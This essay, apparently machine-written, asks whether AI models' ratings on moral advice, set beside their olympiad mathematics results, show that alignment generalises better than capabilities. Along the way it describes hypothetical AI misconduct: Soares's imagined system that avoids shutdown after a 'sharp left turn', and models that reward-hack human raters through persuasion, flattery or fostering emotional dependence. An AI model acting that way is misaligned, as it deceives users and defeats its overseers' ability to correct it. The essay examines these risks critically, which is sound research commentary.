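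Consistency would be very easy to check. A tester could send GPT-4 the letter in fifty different wordings, change the doctor to a lawyer, or give the hidden trust fund to the doctor instead of the doctor's spouse. If GPT-4 told one spouse to confess and the other to protect their privacy, at least one reply would need a better justification.

Suppose the reply had passed all these checks. The facts were right, most couples recovered from such confessions, and GPT-4 gave the same advice fifty times out of fifty. Someone could still object that the doctor has a comfortable home and a job they love, that an inheritance is a private matter, and that the man shouldn't cause his spouse so much pain just to ease his conscience. This person accepts every fact and prediction in the reply, but gives less weight to honesty and more to privacy than the reply does.

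The other tests can limit this disagreement. A rubric can require a reply to mention both honesty and privacy, and a consistency test can show whether an adviser gives them the same importance in similar cases. Most people would probably agree with GPT-4 that the man should confess, and that agreement is some evidence, even though whole societies have agreed on terrible things. But none of these tests can show how much weight honesty and privacy ought to have, so they can't settle whether he should tell his spouse.

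## What the comparison says about how easily models learn human values

GPT-4 got some details wrong in its reply to the man with the trust fund, but it had evidently picked up a good deal about how people think spouses should treat each other. Some people draw a much more hopeful conclusion from answers like this one. They think human values are among the easier things for a model to learn, so a model's decency should keep up with its skills. The olympiad seems to support them, because GPT-4 tied with an ethics columnist well before any model won olympiad gold. In full, the argument goes:

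1. Models matched experts in ethics at some point between 2023 and 2025.
2. Models of that time were far below experts at olympiad proofs.
3. Matching experts means the same thing in both cases.
4. So moral judgment is easier for a model to learn than hard technical skill.
5. So a model's good values will carry over to new situations at least as well as its skills do.

The conclusion matters most to people who worry about the safety of advanced AI, which they usually discuss in terms of alignment and capabilities. A model's alignment is how well its behaviour fits human values, and its capabilities are its skills. Either generalises if it holds up in situations unlike those in the model's training.

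### The writers on each side

Researchers who studied advice have made claims close to the first and third steps. Dillion and colleagues wrote that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", according to Scientific American. Meincke and colleagues open their article with a list of machine victories, including Deep Blue's at chess, Watson's on *Jeopardy!* and AlphaGo's at Go, and later suggest that ethical advice may be "yet another bastion to be taken by technology". They don't claim that ethics was easier than chess. But the games on their list had rules that determined the winner, and a reader who sees moral advice alongside them will probably assume that GPT-4 won in the same way.

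People who defend the last two steps mostly rely on something other than rating studies. One example is Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). The essay compares values with science and technology. Science can grow too complicated for any one person to master because scientists can divide up their work, but "values must remain simple enough to be learned by children within a few years" (quoted by a critic in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*).

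Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its warnings about advanced AI, used to stress how hard it would be to specify what people value in a form that a machine could use. In one of their stories, a genie gets someone's mother out of a building by throwing her out of it. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) draws on conversations with GPT-4 to argue that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had suggested, because anyone can now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. Barnett adds, "I'm not arguing that GPT-4 actually cares about maximizing human value."

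Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, does defend the final step. He began with a remark in a paper on training language models, which conjectured that a reward model usually generalises better than the model it trains. A reward model scores another model's answers so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. Millidge gives five reasons for thinking that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about:

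- Reward models work well even when they are tiny additions to a much larger model.
- A system that is unsure whether something is good can play safe by assuming that it's bad.
- Checking a proof is easier than finding one.
- People's problems rarely come from mistaking bad situations for good ones.
- Young children know what they want long before they can get it.

He also remarks that models' ethical judgments are "not obviously worse than human judgements", but he cites no rating study for this.

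Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expects some system to eventually become good at thinking in general, and therefore at physics, engineering and psychology more or less at once. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the good behaviour trained into the system won't survive it.

### How old the evidence is

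The second step was true of general-purpose models in early 2025, but not for long. Two models reached gold-medal level that July, and two got full marks a year later. Google's specialist systems had already come within a point of gold in 2024.

The evidence on ethics columns still comes from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so anyone who now cites the gap between moral advice and mathematics is comparing advice from 2023 and 2024 with mathematics that models have since mastered.

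Models tied with Appiah on moral advice in 2023 and won olympiad gold in 2025, but a lead of less than two years is only weak evidence about which skill is inherently easier. The order could reflect what companies chose to work on, since a company selling a chatbot needs pleasant, helpful replies long before it needs olympiad proofs.

The first step also needs trimming, because in the studies of ethics columns "experts" nearly always meant Appiah.

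### Two meanings of matching an expert

The weakest step in the argument is assuming that matching Appiah at moral advice is the same sort of achievement as matching a gold medallist at mathematics. Olympiad graders check whether proofs are valid, whereas the advice ratings measure whether readers approved.

If the olympiad had used the advice researchers' method, a hundred members of the public would have read two unlabelled solutions, one by a medallist and one by a model, and picked the more convincing. In early 2025 the models' solutions were fluent and almost always ended with a claim of success, so they might well have tied with the medallists'. Newspapers could then have reported that models had matched human experts at proofs, even though nearly all of the models' proofs were wrong.

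The criterion mattered just as much within mathematics. Models that failed at proofs in early 2025 often did well on the AIME, where only the final number counts. Moral advice can also be judged by easier or harder criteria, although even the strictest is much looser than the standard for a proof.

| | Easier criterion | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, early 2025 | Final answers on the AIME: many models did well | Full proofs on the USA olympiad: most models averaged under 5% |
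| Moral questions, 2023 to 2025 | Readers' preference: GPT-4 level with Appiah or slightly ahead | Philosophers' lists of what good reasoning should include: models met 48% of the criteria about weighing considerations |

The argument takes readers' preference from the bottom row and full proofs from the top one. A comparison within either column would show a much smaller difference between the two subjects, or at least a less clear one. (The figure of 48% has no human score beside it, so it may not be a bad result.)

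Even if both comparisons used the same criterion, matching the experts wouldn't mean the same thing in ethics as in mathematics, because experts in some fields are much further ahead of everyone else. A machine that ties shoelaces as well as the best person in the world need only be slightly better at it than an ordinary adult. Olympiad medallists are far better at olympiad problems than the rest of us, but Kilov and colleagues' raters saw no difference between philosophers' moral answers and laypeople's. If ethics is more like tying shoelaces in this respect, models would reach "expert level" early, however hard moral judgment was to improve.

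### What models did learn easily

A weaker version of the fourth step still holds. In *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), the research organisation FAR AI reported that most models gave the common-sense answer to clear moral questions, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. On unclear ones, such as whether to tell a white lie, most models were uncertain, though a few large commercial models had clear preferences and agreed with each other. This is evidence of moral knowledge that doesn't depend on how people rated the answers.

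Millidge suggests, plausibly, that a model trained to predict human writing has plenty to learn values from because people love to discuss them. But knowing to stop for a pedestrian is the moral counterpart of knowing that 3 + 5 = 8. Such knowledge shows that models learned the widely shared part of morality, but people write to *The Ethicist* about other moral questions.

The argument from children has the same limit. Children quickly learn that hitting is wrong, but as adults they still disagree about inheritance, loyalty and eating meat. Learning something young also doesn't show that it is simple. Children learn their first language within a few years, yet linguists still haven't finished describing the grammar of English.

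### If approval is what makes advice right

The best defence of the ratings comes from moral philosophy. Some theories hold that an action is right because people would endorse it under suitable conditions, for instance if they knew the facts and had thought calmly about everyone affected. If such a theory is correct, moral truth consists of human approval of this kind, and readers who preferred GPT-4's reply were giving evidence about whether it was right.

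Critics of the ratings usually give this reply too little credit. Soares, the leading pessimist here, has a similar target. He thinks any attempt to write down the nature of goodness by hand will fail, and suggests specifying a process for working out the "coherent extrapolation" of human values, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

But the raters were far from those conditions. They read quickly and imagined only the letter-writer's side of the story. Their approval is some evidence of what they would endorse on reflection, but they might change their minds after hearing the other side, as jurors can during a trial.

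A model could also do very well with one set of raters and badly with another. Dillion and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models are less aligned with the moral views of non-Western populations.

Very few people will accept that whatever people approve of now is right, with no further conditions, because a society that approved of slavery would then have been right about slavery. If the view were true, ratings would measure moral truth about as directly as marks measure the validity of proofs.

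Ratings might have a different kind of authority, like that of votes. Schuster and Kilov distinguish reasons to think a system's verdict is correct from political reasons to accept it, like those a losing party has for accepting an election result. They argue that collecting moral judgments from the public provides neither kind of reason when the question is controversial. That seems right about the advice studies, since a hundred people on a survey site are not an electorate, and nobody told them that their ratings would be treated as votes.

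### Whether judging is easier than producing

Another reply is that, although advice and proofs differ, judging something is nearly always easier than producing it. People who couldn't build a chair can tell when one wobbles. Lay readers might likewise recognise good advice they could never have written, and a model might learn to recognise good outcomes well before it can bring them about.

People who label photographs get the clear ones right and disagree about the blurry ones, but a system that learns from enough clear pictures can identify blurry faces that people can't. Schuster and Kilov explain that, in principle, a model could learn in the same way from the crowd's verdicts on easy moral cases and then judge hard ones better than the crowd does. They reject this possibility for controversial cases. One reason to agree with them is that researchers can check the system's answer about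 a blurry photograph against a sharp picture of the same face, but they have no comparable way to check whether the man should confess.

Checking a proof is easy because there is a definite procedure for it, but the judge has to be able to follow that procedure. In 2025, Claude 3.7 gave its own olympiad attempts about twelve times as many points as human judges did. So judging is easier than producing for chairs and for proofs written in Lean, but a judge without a reliable procedure may just be easier to satisfy.

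Millidge's other points have similar problems. Small reward models show that human approval is easy to predict, but they can be small partly because each sits on top of a large model that has already done most of the processing. A reward model trained on human preferences also predicts how good an answer seems to people. Playing safe is good advice for a machine that can decline to act, but the man with the trust fund must either confess or keep the secret. An adviser who is unsure whether confessing is right, and so assumes it's wrong, is telling him to keep the secret. And a toddler who knows exactly what he wants may want something that he shouldn't take.

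### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Even if models do learn moral judgment more easily than mathematics, it doesn't follow that they care about human values. A confidence trickster understands his victim's values very well because his fraud depends on it. A model may know human values only in the sense that it reliably reports what people would approve of. If it cared about them, its choices would depend on them even when nobody was asking moral questions or checking the answers.

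Soares illustrates the gap with a fictional company that trains its system on moral dilemmas. The system learns to answer them correctly, as it learns to answer everything else, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system becomes much more capable and starts avoiding shutdown. Soares considers the finding that GPT can learn to answer moral questions as well as other questions "not much evidence either way about the difficulty of alignment".

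His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, partly by making sex enjoyable. People eventually became clever enough to understand this, but knowing it didn't motivate them to have as many children as possible, and they invented condoms.

Soares's explanation is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so learning any of them pushes a system towards good thinking in general, while no comparable force pushes its goals towards ours. In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a writer at the AI company Goodfire gives an example. Suppose flawed training has left a model with a hunch that the answers to logarithm problems almost always start with the digit 2. When the model uses logarithms to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and a capable model will trace the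 error to the hunch and stop trusting it. Now suppose flawed training has taught a model to be nice and also to make people emotionally dependent on it. If the model notices the second tendency, nothing it observes about the world will show that it is a mistake, so the model will keep or drop it according to what it already values.

The same thing happens in people. An olympiad contestant whose heart races at the sight of a hard problem learns to calm down, because panic lowers their score, but hardly anyone who doesn't want children tries to stop enjoying sex.

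The world does give some feedback about values. If someone became dependent on a chatbot, their friends would complain, and the person might be miserable. But a user's misery counts as a failure only to someone who already cares about the user, whereas almost anyone who wanted a bridge would count its collapse as a failure. This feedback can inform a model that cares about people, but it can't make an indifferent model start caring.

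The strongest argument on the other side is Pope's reply to Soares. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares objected that the essay confused an AI's ability to figure out what humans want with its caring about it. Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread the argument. Pope and Belrose had claimed that training can build human values into the way a model makes decisions more easily than other things it might base decisions on, and that this is easy to do, so a system would be aligned well before it could destroy civilisation. Pope also thinks the analogy with evolution is worthless, because evolution and neural network training differ in specific ways that explain their different results.

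If Pope is right, knowing and caring go together in practice, and the final step may be true. But the advice studies can't settle this disagreement about how training shapes a model's decisions, because they recorded only what GPT-4 wrote when asked for ethical advice. A model that cared about people could have written the same replies as one that merely predicted their approval.

An experiment at OpenAI is more relevant. The researchers wrote realistic situations in fields such as health, law and engineering to test whether a model showed good traits, including concern for human welfare, under pressure or conflicting incentives. They mixed a small amount of this material into a model's training, and the model then improved on dozens of separate tests, including tests for deception, harmful advice and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). Its good behaviour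 therefore spread beyond the situations it was trained on, as expected if the final step is correct.

The result comes from the developer and covers the model's behaviour on tests at its current level of ability. Soares expects models to keep improving on tests like these before the sharp left turn, so the result wouldn't trouble him. He thinks most of the evidence that could give advance warning is already in, and he admits this is inconvenient, because people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it's too late. That makes his prediction hard to test, which is a fair complaint against it but doesn't make it false.

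### What a checker rewards and what a rater rewards

The difference between checking and rating also affects how models learn. Many companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the preferred ones. In mathematics, a program can judge the answers instead. Google rewarded AlphaProof only for proofs accepted by Lean, a program that checks proofs. Human raters, unlike Lean, can reward a wrong answer because it seems right to them.

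Good answers and answers that raters approve are usually the same, which is why training on human feedback works as well as it does. But a model tries many answers during training, so it can find the exceptions. Suppose a rater wrongly approves one bad answer in every thousand. If a model tries a thousand different bad answers and the rater's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With five thousand bad answers, it's over 99%. Training then makes the approved bad answers more common. A correct proof checker, by contrast, accepts no bad proofs, however many a model tries.

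Millidge acknowledges the danger that a model trained directly against a reward model, without restraint, may find answers that score well for bad reasons, especially when the reward model is much weaker than the model being trained.

Raters also tend to err in the same direction, favoring agreement and confidence, so a model can benefit from their mistakes without finding a rare lapse. The Goodfire writer points out that human feedback may reward agreeableness more than sincerity. If so, a model that held the values its trainers describe would probably score worse than one that told raters what they wanted to hear.

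In mathematics, even a flawed test tends to teach a model something useful, because the model has to become cleverer to cheat a good checker. In moral advice, cheating a rater also takes skill, but that skill is persuasion, and learning it doesn't make the model more honest.

GPT-4's training rewarded answers that people preferred, and the advice studies then measured whether people preferred its answers, so its good results were to be expected. The olympiad models' training may also have resembled their test, but that test measured whether the proofs were correct, which is what everyone wanted to know.

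Training can reward the wrong thing in mathematics as well as in ethics. A company that used Claude 3.7's grades to train a model would have rewarded bad proofs, and if the Lean statement of a problem is easier than the original, training can reward a proof of the wrong theorem. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues write in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the paper behind OpenAI's experiment, that reinforcement learning of any kind can bring "unexpected misalignment". Even perfect checking in mathematics would make a model good at mathematics without giving it good values.

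### Advice that nobody can verify may still be good

Most of the advice people have ever followed was unverified, and plenty of it was good. Critics of the hopeful argument sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat GPT-4's advice as worthless because nobody can prove it right. By that standard, nobody should listen to Appiah, a grandmother or a priest either.

The failure of the argument about values doesn't justify pessimism about them either. Even if a good answer to a moral question is poor evidence that a model will act well, it isn't evidence that the model will act badly. Soares's own phrase was "either way", and the case for his pessimism has to come from his reasons for expecting a sharp left turn, not from any weakness in the advice studies.

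Someone with a dilemma has good enough reason to read a model's suggestions and think about them before acting, as they would with a columnist's. Models give the common-sense answer in clear cases and usually bring up considerations worth thinking about, and the person who wrote the letter can easily spot a model's mistakes about the facts in it.

### The two claims side by side

The table gives each claim at its strongest, using the best-documented advice studies and the 2026 olympiad.

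| | Moral advice | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Performers | GPT-4 and GPT-4o against Appiah, and GPT-4 against writers from ten columns | Celia and dots-note-3.0 against 666 school-age contestants |
| Judge | Mostly paid online raters, with some students and a panel of 17 academics and clergy | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |
| Criterion | Perceived quality, such as how useful a reply seems | A complete and correct proof |
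| Ceiling | 7 on the Wharton usefulness scale, with averages around 5, so neither adviser reached it | 42 points, which both models and seven contestants reached |
| Strongest conclusion supported | Readers found replies from 2023 and 2024 models about as good as professional columnists' replies, and often better | In 2026 two models matched the best contestants at solving new olympiad problems |
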